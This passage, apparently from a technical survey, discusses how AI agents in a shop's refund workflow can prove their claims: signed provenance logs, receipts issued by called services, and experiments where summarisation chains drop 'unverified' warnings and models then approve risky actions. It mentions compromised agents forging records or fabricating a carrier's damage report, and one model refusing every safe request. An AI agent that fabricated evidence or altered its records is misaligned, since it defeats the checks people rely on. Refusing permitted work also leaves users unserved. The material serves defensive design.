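If the manager approves a refund at 14:05 and changes her mind at 14:30, the record of her approval still verifies. PCM also has no way to revoke a limit she has granted, so the limit stays valid until it expires. The payments agent should refuse old evidence and check the current state of the order just before paying. Ghosh has designed a later version in which a message would include every record from the cited event onwards, at about 1 KB per record.

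PCM also depends entirely on the signing service. One key signs the messages, the permissions and the log, so a thief who copies it can forge all three. A receiver in another company is also at risk if the parcel carrier runs its own signing service, because a dishonest carrier can record whatever it likes.

### Receipts from the service that did the work

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, avoids relying on the agent's operator by having the called service write the record. In this design, called Sello, the owner of an agent puts a public encryption key in the signed token that authorises the agent. The agent can't replace this key without breaking the token's signature. When the agent calls a service, the service does the following:

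1. It verifies the token and reads the owner's key from it.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the result with its own key.
4. It publishes the signed receipt in a public append-only log.

The owner finds the receipts by searching for a hash of the token. A compromised agent can alter its own records but not these.

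The shop's payment provider could issue a receipt for every refund. Each evening, the shop would compare the receipts with its signing service's log and spot an $850 refund that the support agent never requested. For the lamp, the carrier could issue a receipt containing a hash of the damage report it returned. The shop's server could use the receipt to check, before paying, whether the support agent had passed the report on unchanged or made it up. PCM's proof that the agent reached carrier.example doesn't show whether the report is the one the carrier returned.

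Figuera acknowledges several limits. An agent that never calls the carrier leaves no receipt, so the shop has to treat a missing receipt as a reason to stop. A service can issue false receipts or collude with the agent's operator. Services also have to choose to issue receipts, and none currently has a reason to. PCM doesn't need the called service to cooperate, so a company can adopt it for its own agents without waiting for its partners.

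### When the word "unverified" disappears

Checking evidence helps only if the result reaches whoever makes the decision. Hu also tested a chain of three models. The first summarised a note, which said that an action was authorised but that nobody had verified this. The second shortened the summary for storage, and the third decided whether to approve the action. The decision-making models' average probability of approving a risky action was between 0% and 5% when they saw the original note, and between 57% and 81% when they saw the shortened summary.

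The warning made the models cautious about everything but did not teach them to tell risky actions from safe ones. With the original note, one of the three models also refused every safe request. After the chain removed the warning, none of them refused any safe request.

A better summariser kept the words about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but the probability of approving risky actions was still 43% to 48%. In a separate test, the models approved a claim with no label about as often as one marked "VERIFIED". These were mostly small open models, and newer ones may be more careful, but the results suggest that keeping the wording isn't enough.

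A signature can make the problem worse. If the support agent summarises "the customer says the lamp is broken, not verified" as "lamp broken" and signs that, the payments agent receives a validly signed message without the warning. The signature should therefore also cover the status field that Hu recommends, and code should set that field from the result of the verification check.

PCM requires evidence to come from the sender's own run, so the support agent can't present another agent's proven claim as its own. It has to forward the original message with its evidence, and the payments agent's server checks it again.

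### Which actions justify the extra evidence

PCM adds little computation. A message with a proven approval is about 6 KB and takes about a millisecond to verify, and the model never has to read the evidence. The sender waits about a second for the log to include its latest records. The larger burdens are running the signing service and the executor separately from the agents, and the time people spend approving requests.

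A rough calculation shows when a person's check is worth it. Suppose an employee takes five minutes to look at a photograph and the customer's earlier claims, at a cost of $2.50, and 1% of refund requests are false. If the check catches every false request, it pays for itself when

0.01 × amount > $2.50, or amount > $250.

For the lamp, the expected loss without a check is 85 cents, so the shop should pay automatically and check only a sample of requests. The shop can use that sample to estimate how often requests are false and adjust the threshold for checking. If 5% were false, the threshold would fall to $50.

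Reversibility matters as well as the size of the payment, so an action that is hard to undo justifies more evidence than one the shop can reverse the next day.

| Action | Evidence worth requiring |
| --- | --- |
| Looking up an order or drafting a reply | A valid signature |
| Refunding $85 to the original card | A valid signature, a matching order record and a limit on refunds per customer |
| Refunding $850, or paying a new card | A person's recorded approval of that exact amount and payee |
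| Releasing new software | A test result that a separate executor recorded for that exact version |
| Buying goods for a customer | A budget from the customer, or confirmation of any dearer choice |
| Giving work to an unknown agent from a catalogue | A verified publisher, a check of the card's text and a person's decision |

The shop should keep the number of approvals low. An employee who has to confirm fifty refunds an hour will soon approve them without looking, and the signing service will record each approval as genuine.
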